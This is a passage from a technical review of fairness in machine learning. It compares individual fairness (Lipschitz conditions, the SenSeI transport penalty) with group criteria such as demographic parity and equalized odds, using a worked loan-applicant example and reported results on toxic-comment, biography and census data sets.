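The score $0.05q$ treats equally qualified applicants alike, and its penalty is tiny. But group A is two points better qualified on average, so the groups' mean scores are 0.3 and 0.2. The score in the last row closes this gap by giving group B a bonus of 0.1. Both groups' scores are now spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.4, so their approval rates are equal under any cut-off. However, the penalty rises to 0.1, because changing only an applicant's name changes the score by 0.1. A parity gap of zero therefore does not guarantee a low penalty, and a score with a low penalty can have a parity gap twenty times as large as that penalty.

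The criteria agree about the biased score, since removing the bonus for group A lowers all three numbers. They disagree only after that, when the remaining gap comes from the difference in qualifications.

If the bank applies a cut-off and approves everybody with $0.05q \ge 0.25$, it approves exactly those who would repay, which satisfies equalized odds. But it also approves 75 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of group B, a parity gap five times as large as the gap in average scores.

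### When individual fairness implies parity

Dwork and colleagues worked out how large a parity gap the Lipschitz condition allows. The answer depends on the earthmover distance $W$ between the groups, which is the smallest average fair distance by which one must move the members of one group to make them match the other. For a classifier with Lipschitz constant $L$,

$$\text{parity gap} \le L\,W .$$

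The proof takes any matching of the two groups, with $X$ drawn from group A and its partner $X'$ from group B. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[h(X)] - \mathbb{E}[h(X')]\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,|h(X) - h(X')| \;\le\; L\,\mathbb{E}\big[d_X(X, X')\big].$$

The left side equals the parity gap for every matching, so we can choose the matching with the smallest average distance, which makes the right side $LW$.

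Dwork and colleagues set $L = 1$ and proved that the bound is exact if no two people are more than 1 apart. Finding the Lipschitz score with the largest parity gap is a linear program, and its dual is the problem of matching the groups as cheaply as possible. The two problems have the same optimal value, except that a score must also stay between 0 and 1. If no distance exceeds 1, one can shift the best score so that its lowest value is 0, and its highest value is then at most 1. Without this condition the bound can be far too large. Two groups that are five units apart have an earthmover distance of 5, but no parity gap can exceed 1. (The equality also needs the triangle inequality, which squared distances violate.)

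In the applicant example, one can match each group A applicant with the group B applicant who has two fewer points. The average distance is 2 for qualifications and 0.1 for the name, so $W = 2.1$. No matching has a smaller average distance, because the average qualifications differ by 2 and every match pairs applicants from different groups. The score $0.05q$ has Lipschitz constant 0.05, so its parity gap is at most 0.105; the actual gap is 0.1. The score $0.05q + 0.005s$ has the same constant and reaches the bound. The biased score has constant 2, so its bound is 4.2, which is too large to be informative.

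The transport penalty has a similar bound. One plan open to the adversary is to move everybody to their partner in the other group. It moves people by $W$ on average and changes the average output by at least the parity gap. Because the penalty per unit of budget never rises,

$$\text{parity gap} \;\le\; R(W) \;\le\; \frac{W}{\varepsilon}\,R(\varepsilon) \quad \text{for } \varepsilon \le W.$$

At the large budget of 2.1, the biased score has a penalty of 0.3, equal to its parity gap. At the sensible budget of 0.1, the factor $W/\varepsilon$ is 21, and multiplying it by the penalty of 0.005 for $0.05q$ again gives 0.105. A developer who wanted to guarantee a parity gap of 0.01 in this way would need a penalty below 0.0005, which would cut the weight on qualifications to less than a tenth of its current value.

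Individual fairness therefore also produces parity when the groups are nearly alike under the fair metric. The theorem implies that the farther apart the groups are, the larger the disparity a Lipschitz classifier can have. This is at odds with the suggestion by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, a review of methods that pursue both goals, that Lipschitz constraints can also reduce group disparities when the groups occupy well-separated regions.

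### Parity with unfair treatment

Dwork and colleagues gave three examples where parity holds but individuals are plainly treated unfairly. In one, a minority steers its most talented students towards engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An employer that treats a finance background as a sign of talent can hire from both groups at equal rates, but it will get the majority's most talented candidates and the minority's less talented ones. Nobody intended this, and the employer could avoid it only by taking group membership into account.

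Another case is a firm that interviews weak minority candidates to build a record against the whole group. A careless firm can produce a similar record by accident if it picks minority candidates at random. A bank could similarly give applicants in group A the score $0.05q$ and those in group B the score $0.5 - 0.05q$. Both groups' scores again spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.4, so parity holds at every cut-off, but the least qualified members of group B now get the highest scores. The transport penalty at a budget of 0.1 is about 0.125, because changing an applicant's name changes most scores by a large amount.

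The last case is possible because parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subgroups. Suppose an advertisement must reach HIV-positive people at the same rate as everybody else, but the advertiser wants to reach only those who have AIDS. The advertiser can show them the advertisement, withhold it from other HIV-positive people and still meet the required rate. Anyone who responds has then revealed something about their health.

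Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, reply that these cases arise partly from using parity alone. If the developer picks the most accurate score that satisfies parity, random or malicious selection within a group disappears, because it lowers accuracy. The developer would reject the reversed score for group B in favor of $0.05q + 0.1(1-s)$, which still ranks the better applicants higher. This reply assumes that the original predictions rank people correctly within each group, which they do not in the case of the engineers.

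### Preferential treatment

The Lipschitz condition alone can also permit gross discrimination, as Dwork and colleagues showed with an example about loans. In the example, 10 of 100 people belong to a minority, and the metric places a cluster with low credit scores far from one with high scores. The low cluster holds 9 of the 10 minority members and 9 of the 90 others. A hostile lender can show the low cluster an insulting message instead of the ordinary loan advertisement. This satisfies the condition because it treats everybody in the cluster alike, but it drives away 90 per cent of the minority and only 10 per cent of the majority.

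Adding parity to the Lipschitz condition makes the problem nearly trivial. To give the minority the better offer as often as the majority, the lender must treat the low cluster almost like the high one. Majority members of the low cluster must get the same treatment as their minority neighbours, so everyone has nearly the same chance of the better offer, whatever their credit.

The relaxation that Dwork and colleagues proposed for affirmative action gives up the condition between groups and keeps it within each group. It has two steps:

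1. Assign each minority member a mixture of majority members, so that the minority as a whole covers the majority evenly. The mixtures should be as close as possible to the people they stand for, and similar minority members must get similar mixtures.
2. Solve the original linear program for the majority only, with the losses on minority members added in. Each minority member then receives the average treatment of the people in their mixture.

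The result satisfies parity up to a chosen slack and the Lipschitz condition within each group. The condition can fail between groups, but each minority member's largest violation against any majority member, averaged over the minority, is at most the average distance between minority members and the people in their mixtures. Dwork and colleagues argue that distances between groups may be less reliable than distances within them, which is a further reason to relax the condition between groups.

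Matching applicants one-to-one by rank is a simpler version of the first step. It pairs a group B applicant who has $q = 4$ with a group A applicant who has $q = 6$. If group A keeps the score $0.05q$, group B gets $0.05(q + 2)$, which is the equalising score from the table.

### Optimal transport that enforces parity

Several group-fairness methods also use optimal transport and are easy to confuse with the transport penalty. These methods move scores to remove a difference between groups. In the transport penalty, an adversary changes inputs to find cases where the model treats similar people differently.

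*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) finds, among scores with exact parity, the one closest in squared error to the best unconstrained prediction. The method maps each group's scores onto a common distribution between them. Xu and Strohmer illustrate the same method with predicted university grades. If there are equal numbers of men and women, a man and a woman at the same percentile of their own groups both receive the average of their two predictions. For the applicants, every group A score falls by 0.05 and every group B score rises by 0.05, so group A's median of 0.30 and group B's median of 0.20 both become 0.25.

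Xu and Strohmer call the principle behind this "relative similarity": people with the same rank in their own group should get the same result. Individual fairness requires absolute similarity, which ignores the group. They proved that the two conflict whenever the original scores lack parity and the correction is defined for every score in every group. In that case, neither the most accurate score with parity nor any partial correction toward it satisfies the Lipschitz condition, for any constant. In the example, two applicants from different groups with an original score of 0.25 end up with 0.20 and 0.30. Xu and Strohmer measure similarity by the original score, so these two are at distance zero, and no constant is large enough to permit different results. Adding zero-mean random noise does not help, because the expected scores still differ.

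The theorem assumes that group membership adds no distance between inputs, which is true of most fair metrics. If changing the name adds 0.1 to the distance, the corrected score satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but with a constant of 1 instead of 0.05.

A looser rule can allow a partial correction. Suppose that applicants whose original scores differ by less than 0.02 must end up less than 0.07 apart. The full correction breaks this rule because it can separate them by almost 0.12. Xu and Strohmer's result guarantees that half of the correction satisfies the rule, which leaves a parity gap of 0.05. They also show that applying such a correction to a classifier that already satisfies the Lipschitz condition adds at most twice the largest shift to any output distance. The same bound holds for the transport penalty. At a budget of 0.1, the penalty of $0.05q$ is 0.005. It can rise to at most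 0.105, and it actually rises to 0.1.

*Matching Code and Law* (2017) also moves scores towards a common distribution and lets the developer choose how far to move them. It treats the conflict between individual and group fairness as settled in advance and holds that individual fairness makes sense only within groups.

The regulariser in *Optimal Transport of Classifiers to Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) is the closest in form to the transport penalty. The paper adds to the training loss the minimum transport cost of turning the classifier's scores into scores that satisfy a group criterion, such as demographic parity or equalized odds. The transport can move score from one person to another, at a cost that grows with the distance between them, but it must keep the total score the same. Solving this problem exactly gives a cost that gradient methods cannot use, so the paper adds a smoothing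 term and then subtracts a correction that makes the cost zero for a classifier that already satisfies the criterion.

Distance has opposite effects in the two penalties. Buyl and De Bie's penalty treats a group difference as worse when score must move between very different people, whereas differences between such people matter least under individual fairness. With the applicants' fair metric as the transport cost, the lowest-cost way to give $0.05q$ parity is to transfer score between people who differ only in name. Such pairs exist only for qualifications between 4 and 6, which cover half of each group. In that range, group A must lose 0.1 on average and group B must gain 0.1, so applicants who had equal scores would end up 0.2 apart. The regulariser penalises this change very little, although the change violates individual fairness more than the uniform bonus of 0.1 does.

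### Two kinds of stability

Taturyan and colleagues describe individual and group fairness as two cases of one idea, that a classifier is fair if its predictions remain stable when the population changes in a certain way. In individual fairness, the change moves people a short distance under the fair metric, while in group fairness only the proportions of the groups change.

Let $\pi$ be the share of group A in the population, and let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the average scores in the two groups. The average score of the whole population is

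$$P(\pi) = r_B + \pi\,(r_A - r_B).$$

This is a straight line in $\pi$ whose steepness is the parity gap, so demographic parity holds exactly when the line is flat. With the score $0.05q$, a bank would approve 21 per cent of applicants in a town where one in ten belongs to group A and 29 per cent in a town where nine in ten do. If the proportions change only among people with the favourable label, a flat line means that the groups have equal true positive rates, which is one part of equalized odds.

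Both kinds of unfairness are then Lipschitz constants, one with respect to the distance between people and the other with respect to a group's share of the population. Neither property implies the other. The equalising score averages 0.3 whatever the proportions, but changing a person's name still moves it by 0.1. For individual fairness, Taturyan and colleagues have to perturb one person at a time, because their measure compares distributions of predictions and would not detect a swap of names that leaves the population unchanged.

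Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that methods for the two kinds of fairness remain "structurally different", and they develop a training method only for groups. Their method combines classifiers trained on populations with different group proportions and keeps the overall approval rate near a target at every proportion. They trained it on Californian census data and tested it on 11 other states, where the approval rate stayed closer to the target than under the rival methods. This guarantee is useful for a bank that expands into new regions, but it doesn't ensure that two similar applicants receive similar treatment.

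### What training for one does to the other

Wicker and colleagues measured group gaps after training for individual fairness in models that predict income, employment and health insurance coverage from American census data. They compared ordinary training, worst-case loss training and three methods of their own. One of the three, the local method, penalises a bound on how much the output can change for inputs near each person's. The other two penalise a lower bound and an upper bound, respectively, on their distributional measure, which also lets the population shift.

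| Training | Income: parity | Income: odds | Employment: parity | Employment: odds | Coverage: parity | Coverage: odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.074 | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.103 | 0.006 | 0.023 |
| Worst-case loss | 0.009 | 0.139 | 0.049 | 0.156 | 0.055 | 0.112 |
| Local bound | 0.013 | 0.081 | 0.030 | 0.119 | 0.033 | 0.070 |
| Distributional, lower bound | 0.021 | 0.157 | 0.016 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.069 |
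| Distributional, upper bound | 0.000 | 0.094 | 0.009 | 0.082 | 0.028 | 0.064 |

On the income data, every fair method shrank the parity gap from 0.074 to between 0 and 0.021 but widened the equalized-odds gap from 0.027 to between 0.081 and 0.157. On the coverage data, all four methods widened both gaps.

Wicker and colleagues conclude that their training improves group fairness more often than not. This is true of their upper-bound method, which reduced five of nine group gaps, counting equal opportunity (the version of equalized odds that compares only true-positive rates). Across all three of their methods, only 10 of 27 gaps fell. The table gives no measure of spread, so the smaller differences may be noise.

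The applicant example may explain why the gaps can move in opposite directions. Raising the bonus for group B from 0.05 to 0.1 closes the parity gap but opens an equalized-odds gap, because the groups repay at different rates. A classifier that stops using group-related information can have the same effect on the income data. The coverage results may have a different cause, since a parity gap near zero can come from two offsetting influences, as in the equalising score. Training for individual fairness would remove the bonus for group B but leave the difference in qualifications, so the parity gap would grow from 0 to 0.1.

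There is less evidence for the reverse effect, that improving group fairness can worsen individual fairness. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite a 2022 thesis by Wanying Zhou for it. According to *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025), Zhou tested this on the Adult census data with a disparate impact remover, a method that aims for parity between groups.

A developer who wants both can add both penalties to the loss. Benítez-Peña and colleagues give the general form,

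$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda_{\text{GF}}\,\Phi_{\text{group}}(h) + \lambda_{\text{IF}}\,\Psi_{\text{individual}}(h),$$

where the two weights set the importance of group and individual fairness. Such regularisation is the most common approach in their review. For the applicants, let $\Phi$ be the parity gap and $\Psi$ the transport penalty at a budget of 0.1, and leave the prediction loss aside. As the bonus for group B grows from 0.005 to 0.1, every reduction in the gap raises the penalty by the same amount. If parity has the larger weight, the best bonus is therefore 0.1, and if individual fairness does, it is at most 0.005. The result flips as one weight overtakes the other, and only the prediction loss makes the change gradual.

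Benítez-Peña and colleagues found little guidance on how to choose such weights. They also found that the experiments rely heavily on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit data sets, and that only 56 per cent of the methods have public code.

### Is the conflict real?

Binns argues that trading one measure against the other is usually a mistake, because the measures do not stand for opposing principles. He thinks people disagree instead about where the differences between groups come from. In one of his examples, a bank finds that women have worse repayment records than men, partly because clerks were more lenient with men who paid late. If the bank considers this unjust, it can require equal approval rates, or it can keep individual fairness and adjust the metric so that a woman with a late payment counts as similar to a man whose clerk overlooked one.

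If the bank instead believes that the records reflect people's own choices, it can compare the raw records. The matching group criterion is then equal calibration, under which 70 per cent of people with a score of 0.7 repay in both groups. Individual and group measures conflict when a developer takes the individual measure from one view and the group measure from the other. Group criteria conflict with each other in the same way. In the dispute over the COMPAS risk scores, equal false-positive rates and equal calibration could not both hold.

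In the applicant example, suppose the bank attributes group B's two-point shortfall to worse schools and adds the points back in the metric, as in the earlier affirmative-action example. The earthmover distance between the groups drops from 2.1 to 0.1, and the two scores' penalties at a budget of 0.1 swap. The equalising score $0.05q + 0.1(1-s)$ now has a penalty of 0.005, and $0.05q$ has a penalty of 0.1. Dwork and colleagues had already suggested looking for a metric that puts the groups close together while staying as close as possible to the original.

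Binns also rejects the argument that individual fairness is preferable to group fairness because it treats people as individuals. A classifier scores each applicant using what it learned from earlier people with the same features. If the data do not record someone's circumstances, that person gets the same score as everyone else with the same record, no matter how fair the metric is.

This argument is compatible with Xu and Strohmer's theorem, because the theorem takes the measure of similarity as given and Binns asks which measure to use. People who disagree about the cause of the gap will also disagree about the metric, so the argument doesn't settle the dispute. Still, the metric can express views that demographic parity cannot. For example, a bank that blames the schools for one of the two missing points can add one point to group B's qualifications. The score $0.05q + 0.05(1-s)$ then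 has the low penalty, and the remaining parity gap of 0.05 is the part that the bank considers justified.

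## Does the penalty make classifiers fairer, and at what cost?

Yurochkin and Sun tested SenSeI on three tasks: detecting toxic comments, predicting occupations from short biographies, and predicting income from census records. For each task, they compared a network trained with the transport penalty to one trained without it. Their tables mostly show how often a prediction changes when a sensitive detail of the input changes, and do not include the value of the transport penalty itself.

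### What the measures count

Prediction consistency is the share of people, or texts, whose predicted class stays the same under every swap on a fixed list. It depends on decisions rather than scores, so the cut-off makes a large difference. If the bank uses the biased applicant score, $0.05q + 0.2s$, and approves scores of at least 0.3, everybody with a group A name gets a loan, but applicants with a group B name need $q \ge 6$. Changing the name changes the decision for everyone below 6, so consistency is 0.25. If the cut-off is 0.65, the bank rejects everybody under either name, so consistency is 1.

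Consistency also depends on the number of swaps. Suppose each of 49 replacement words has a 1 per cent chance of changing the verdict on a comment, independently of the others. The probability that none of them changes it is then 0.61. A classifier with a consistency of 0.62 over 50 versions of a text may therefore change its verdict less often per swap than one with a consistency of 0.94 over two versions.

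The counterfactual token score uses probabilities instead of decisions, and lower is better. For toxic comments, it is the standard deviation of the predicted probability across the versions of a comment, averaged over comments. For biographies, it is the average squared distance between the class probabilities for the two versions of each biography.

Balanced accuracy is the share of cases a classifier gets right in each class, averaged over the classes. On the income data, a classifier that predicts a low income for everybody is right about 75 per cent of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent. Zhao and Ng add a violation rate, the share of people whose score differs from the weighted average of their neighbours' scores by more than a tolerance.

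A constant prediction scores perfectly on every one of these fairness measures, so a gain in fairness means little until we compare it with the loss in accuracy. A serious method has to do better than the following crude one. With two classes, a developer could replace the predictions for a random share $t$ of people with coin flips, using the same flip for all versions of a person. This multiplies both the share of inconsistent predictions and the amount by which balanced accuracy exceeds one half by $1 - t$.

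### Toxic comments and biographies

The toxic comments came from a public competition. Yurochkin and Sun used only those that human annotators had labelled with an identity context, such as "muslim" or "white". In each of ten repetitions, they picked 25 identity words at random from a list of 50, swapped them in the training comments, and built the fair metric from the resulting changes in the BERT vectors. The test used all 50 words.

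The other text data set has 400,000 biographies and 28 occupations. Its metric came from swapping male and female pronouns. The test also swapped titles and replaced each name with a random name of the other gender, so it went a little beyond the changes used to define the metric.

| Training | Toxic: balanced accuracy | Toxic: consistency | Toxic: token score | Biographies: balanced accuracy | Biographies: consistency | Biographies: token score |
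|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.807 | 0.621 | 0.072 | 0.842 | 0.942 | 0.028 |
| Transport penalty (SenSeI) | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.029 | 0.843 | 0.977 | 0.003 |
| Worst-case loss (SenSR) | 0.794 | 0.729 | 0.043 | 0.842 | 0.976 | 0.004 |
| Logit pairing | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 | 0.841 | 0.974 | 0.005 |

In toxic-comment detection, SenSeI reduced the share of inconsistent verdicts from 37.9 to 22.7 per cent and lost 1.6 points of balanced accuracy. Deciding enough comments by coin flip to lose the same accuracy would have reduced that share only to about 36 per cent, so the loss of accuracy explains little of the improvement. Even with the penalty, more than a fifth of the comments that mention an identity still get a different verdict when the identity word is replaced with at least one of the alternatives.

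The order of the fair methods is less certain. SenSeI's consistency is 0.010 higher than logit pairing's, but each method's consistency varied by more than 0.04 between repetitions. Its lead over worst-case loss training is 0.044, which is fairly credible as an average over ten repetitions. Yurochkin and Sun argue that SenSeI should cope better with unfamiliar words because it searches for a counterpart of every comment. Logit pairing can change only comments that contain a word it knows. Separate results for the 25 words left out of training would test this directly, but they report only the combined figure. When they varied the penalty weight, SenSeI had a lower token score than logit pairing at every setting.

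On the biographies, all three fair methods more than halved the share of inconsistent predictions, and none lost a noticeable amount of accuracy. The difference of 0.001 between SenSeI and ordinary training is well within the variation between repetitions. (The comparison does not isolate the penalty perfectly. The grid search settled on a learning rate ten times as large for the fair methods as for ordinary training, with the same number of steps.)

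Gaps between groups also shrank. For the toxic comments, the standard deviation of accuracy across nine identity groups fell from 0.081 to 0.052. For the biographies, Yurochkin and Sun compared how often the classifier correctly labels men and women in the same occupation. The root-mean-square gap over the 28 occupations fell from 0.120 to 0.086 with SenSeI and to 0.087 with both other methods.

### Income

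The Adult data set holds census records of about 45,000 people, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Spouse consistency measures how often the prediction stays the same when "husband" is swapped with "wife". The other consistency measure is how often the prediction stays the same across all four combinations of race and gender, both recorded as binary. Each gap in the table is the root mean square of two differences between groups in the share of correct predictions, one for each income class. Equalized odds requires both differences to be zero.

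| Training | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Race and gender consistency | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 0.848 | 0.865 | 0.179 | 0.089 |
| Sensitive directions deleted | 82.7% | 0.868 | 1.000 | 0.145 | 0.064 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.082 | 0.070 |
| Worst-case loss (SenSR) | 78.9% | 0.934 | 0.984 | 0.068 | 0.055 |
| Transport penalty (SenSeI) | 76.8% | 0.945 | 0.963 | 0.043 | 0.054 |

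SenSeI has the highest spouse consistency and the smallest gaps, but the lowest accuracy. Among 1,000 people with high incomes and 1,000 with low incomes, a classifier with ordinary training makes about 342 mistakes and one trained with SenSeI about 464. Coin flips with the same loss of accuracy would give a spouse consistency of only 0.876 and a gender gap of 0.146, so again the lost accuracy alone does not explain the gains. It is doubtful that the gains justify the further loss of accuracy compared with worst-case loss training. SenSeI's balanced accuracy is 2.1 points lower, while its spouse consistency is only 0.011 higher and its gender gap is smaller. It is also less consistent across race and gender.

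Yurochkin and Sun copied every row except their own from the earlier SenSR experiments. They left out logit pairing because they found it unclear how to define counterfactuals for these data. Yet the consistency test changes only gender, race and "husband" or "wife", and logit pairing could have trained on the same changes.

Adversarial debiasing, a group-fairness method, more than halves the gender gap but scores lower than ordinary training on both consistency measures. Improving a group criterion can therefore make the treatment of individuals less consistent in practice.

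The equalized-odds gaps fell here, whereas every fair method in the census experiments of Wicker and colleagues widened that gap for income. This apparent contradiction may arise because the ordinary classifier here started with a gap of 0.179 for gender, while theirs started at only 0.027, leaving much less to remove.

### Why the cost differs between tasks

In the biographies, the text usually reveals the occupation even without the pronouns. "She went to law school" points to a legal career as clearly as "He went to law school" does, so the classifier loses little accuracy by ignoring the pronoun. Yurochkin and Sun suggest that ignoring gender may even help a classifier avoid misleading associations between gender and occupation.

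In the toxic comment data, identity words help predict the label because many of the toxic comments mention these identities. The test comments come from the same source and contain the same pattern, so a classifier that stops using it loses accuracy on the test, even though a moderator would not want it to flag a comment for the word "gay". Part of the measured loss of accuracy is therefore the intended effect of the penalty. Because the budget was zero, the penalty restricted only the use of the sensitive directions.

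The income results need a different explanation. In the row for deleted directions, a classifier trained without race, gender and the gender-predicting direction loses only 0.2 points of balanced accuracy. Most of SenSeI's 6.1-point loss must therefore come from something other than ignoring these directions.

The most likely source of the loss is the rest of the budget. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the adversary can also make small changes to education, hours worked and every other feature, and a penalty weight of 40 discourages steep responses to those changes. The metric still puts some distance between a husband and a wife, so a flatter classifier treats them more alike. That would explain why SenSeI reaches a spouse consistency of 0.945, while deleting the directions achieves only 0.868. Imperfect optimisation may also account for some of the loss. A run with the same weight and a budget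 of zero would separate the two effects.

### The comparison by Zhao and Ng

In October 2026, Zhao and Ng compared SenSeI and SenSR with penalties based on a graph of similar people, again on Adult. They also included label flipping, the method of *iFlipper* (2022), which changes some training labels so that similar people have the same label more often and then trains as usual. The last two columns are violation rates at two tolerances.

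| Training | Balanced accuracy | Violations above 0.005 | Violations above 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss (SenSR) | 0.767 | 0.500 | 0.674 |
| Transport penalty (SenSeI) | 0.710 | 0.194 | 0.481 |
| Label flipping, three settings | 0.748–0.758 | 0.547–0.564 | 0.652–0.666 |
| Graph Laplacian | 0.735 | 0.180 | 0.341 |
| Neighbourhood average of probabilities | 0.737 | 0.181 | 0.326 |
| Neighbourhood average of logits | 0.735 | 0.177 | 0.320 |

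The graph penalties achieve roughly 2.5 points higher balanced accuracy than SenSeI at about the same violation rate. With about 9,300 people in the test set, the sampling error of balanced accuracy is about half a point, so the choice of test people alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The differences among the graph penalties are too small to be meaningful.

The set-up favours the graph penalties in several ways. The violation rate counts large residuals, and the neighbourhood-average penalty minimises the squares of the same residuals. Zhao and Ng ran SenSeI once, at its default settings, but tried 13 weights for each graph penalty and reported the one whose violation rate came closest to SenSeI's. The defaults may suit these data poorly, since Yurochkin and Sun chose different settings for each data set by grid search. Zhao and Ng also removed the sensitive attributes and projected out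 the related directions before training any of the models. After that, SenSeI could do little except smooth the response to the remaining features, which is probably what lowers its accuracy most on Adult.

Zhao and Ng checked their penalty with measures that it does not minimise. One is the average difference in predicted probability between neighbours, in which differences in opposite directions do not cancel out. As the weight on the neighbourhood average of probabilities rose from 0 to 500, the average residual on Adult fell by 81 per cent, from 0.075 to 0.014, but the average difference between neighbours fell by only 25 per cent, from 0.262 to 0.197. Some of the remaining difference may be legitimate, because the loose threshold counts between 5 and 10 per cent of all pairs as neighbours.

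Another measure is the share of a person's five nearest neighbours who get the same yes-or-no prediction as that person. Its average rose from 0.893 to 0.947. But the two measures often flag different people as treated inconsistently. For the model without a fairness penalty, the rank correlation between them is 0.26 on Adult and about zero on COMPAS, the data on criminal defendants.

Zhao and Ng also report that spouse consistency and race and gender consistency generally rise with the weight on the graph penalties. The race and gender figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the set-up, because the classifier never receives those attributes, so swapping them cannot change its prediction. These additional checks leave out SenSeI and SenSR, so they cannot show whether SenSeI would score better on a neutral measure.

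Balanced accuracy may also overstate how much smoothing harms the classifier. A penalty that pulls all scores towards the average pushes some high earners below a fixed cut-off, even if the order of the scores stays the same. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random high earner scores above a random low earner, does not depend on the cut-off. On Adult it stayed between 0.870 and 0.880 at all 13 weights on the neighbourhood average of probabilities, so a lower cut-off might recover much of the lost balanced accuracy. Zhao and Ng do not give this area for SenSeI, so its loss of balanced accuracy could come partly from the fixed cut-off or could reflect a real loss of information.

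### Tests on pairs of real people

*Learning Antidote Data to Individual Unfairness* (Li, Xia and Liu, 2022) tests SenSeI on pairs of real people instead of invented swaps. The two people in each pair have the same label but different sensitive attributes, differ in at most one other categorical feature, and are close on every numerical feature. The paper's own method trains a generator to produce realistic people comparable to those in the data. In the version shown here, training then uses the generated person with the highest loss.

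The table gives the average difference in score within a pair, in percentage points, first for pairs with a positive label, then for pairs with a negative one. The sensitive attribute is marital status for Adult, race for law students' bar exam results, sex for occupations in the Dutch census, and age for results at an online university.

| Data | Ordinary | Attribute deleted | SenSR | SenSeI | Generated people |
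|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 33.2 / 13.0 | 32.9 / 11.8 | 28.7 / 14.9 | 27.9 / 13.2 | 17.5 / 5.5 |
| Law students | 5.4 / 12.6 | 2.0 / 5.3 | 2.6 / 5.6 | 7.0 / 18.2 | 1.5 / 4.1 |
| Dutch census | 15.9 / 21.4 | 8.2 / 8.2 | 8.5 / 7.7 | 16.2 / 22.0 | 6.3 / 4.9 |
| Online students | 6.6 / 6.8 | 4.8 / 4.8 | 5.0 / 4.2 | 5.5 / 5.5 | 2.9 / 4.0 |

SenSeI did much worse in these results than in the original ones. It clearly reduced both differences only for the online students. For the law students, both differences were larger than with ordinary training. On the three data sets other than Adult, SenSeI did worse than deleting the sensitive attribute and worse than SenSR, the method it was supposed to improve on.

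Li and colleagues mostly kept the rival methods' default settings, changing some only to prevent failures. On the Dutch data, SenSeI's accuracy and its differences within pairs both stayed close to those of ordinary training, which suggests that the penalty was too weak to matter. Tuning it for each data set would probably make it more effective. Some of the averages also come from few pairs, with only 193 positive test pairs for Adult and 118 negative ones for the law students. Even so, the results show that a developer cannot expect the default settings to make a new classifier fairer.

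Li and colleagues blame unrealistic counterparts, such as a person recorded as having half a bachelor's degree and half a doctorate. To check how much useful information the counterparts contain, they trained new classifiers on Adult using only people from SenSeI's search or only people from their own generator. Accuracy was 54 per cent with SenSeI's people and 78 per cent with the generator's, compared with 85 per cent with the real data. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SenSeI, because its search looks for inputs where the output changes most, and those inputs are not meant to replace a training set.

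### Gaps in the evidence

Recent comparisons are scarce. Ehyaei and colleagues tested their causal version of worst-case loss training on Adult and COMPAS but did not compare it with SenSR or SenSeI. Olson and colleagues used SenSeI in 2026 but did not compare it with other training methods.

SenSR has a longer record, though mostly on the same two data sets. *iFlipper* combined it with label flipping on Adult and raised race and gender consistency from 0.919 to 0.992 and spouse consistency from 0.867 to 0.984, while plain accuracy fell from 85.5 to 82.9 per cent. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) applied a statistical test to classifiers trained on COMPAS. In ten repetitions, the test rejected individual fairness every time for ordinary training, twice for training on inputs without the sensitive directions, and never for SenSR.

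Vargo and colleagues found on COMPAS that the type of model can matter as much as a fairness method. Ordinary boosted trees had a gender consistency of 0.944, against 0.841 for an ordinary neural network, and were only half a percentage point less accurate. A network trained with SenSR was about as accurate as their fair boosting method but less fair on both individual and group measures. So for tabular data, it makes sense to try an ordinary tree model before using a method that runs a search at every training step.

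All the tabular data sets are small by current standards. Adult covers fewer than 50,000 people and COMPAS about 7,000, and Li and colleagues cite a warning that COMPAS may be a poor test of fairness methods. The text experiments use BERT, a model from 2018, and train only a small network on top of it. They give no direct evidence about penalising a whole language model, or about systems that write text instead of choosing a class.

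Another weakness is that the swap tests repeat many of the changes that defined the metric. On Adult, the test changes the race and gender coordinates, which the metric ignores. Li and colleagues point out that deleting the sensitive attributes is enough to pass such a test perfectly. *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning* (2024) also found that a model can have high prediction consistency but gain little on the paper's graph-based measure of fairness. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) still uses a swap test, measuring individual fairness by flipping the sensitive variable and leaving every other input unchanged.

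## Does a low penalty prove that a classifier is fair?

A low penalty does not prove that a classifier is fair. Suppose a developer computes the transport penalty after training, with a budget of 0.1, and gets 0.02. That number is an average, so some people may fare much worse. It also comes from a sample of the population and from a search that may have missed the worst counterparts. A classifier that ignores its input would get an even lower number.

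### From an average to a person

Yurochkin and Sun prove a guarantee that covers most people, though nobody in particular. For each person $x$, let $g(x)$ be the largest output change within the budget distance:

$$g(x) = \sup_{d_X(x,x') \le \varepsilon} d_Y\big(h(x), h(x')\big).$$

The average of $g(X)$ never exceeds the transport penalty, because moving everybody to these counterparts respects the budget. If the penalty is at most $\delta$, so is this average. Now let $p$ be the share of people with $g(x) \ge \tau$. They alone contribute at least $p\tau$ to the average, and nobody contributes less than zero, so $p\tau \le \delta$. This argument is Markov's inequality, and it gives

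$$\Pr\big[g(X) \ge \tau\big] \le \frac{\delta}{\tau}.$$

With a penalty of 0.02, up to 20 per cent of people may have a similar counterpart whose score differs by 0.1 or more. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent requires a penalty of 0.001. The limit also does not show which people are affected. If a minority makes up a fifth of the population, all its members could be among them.

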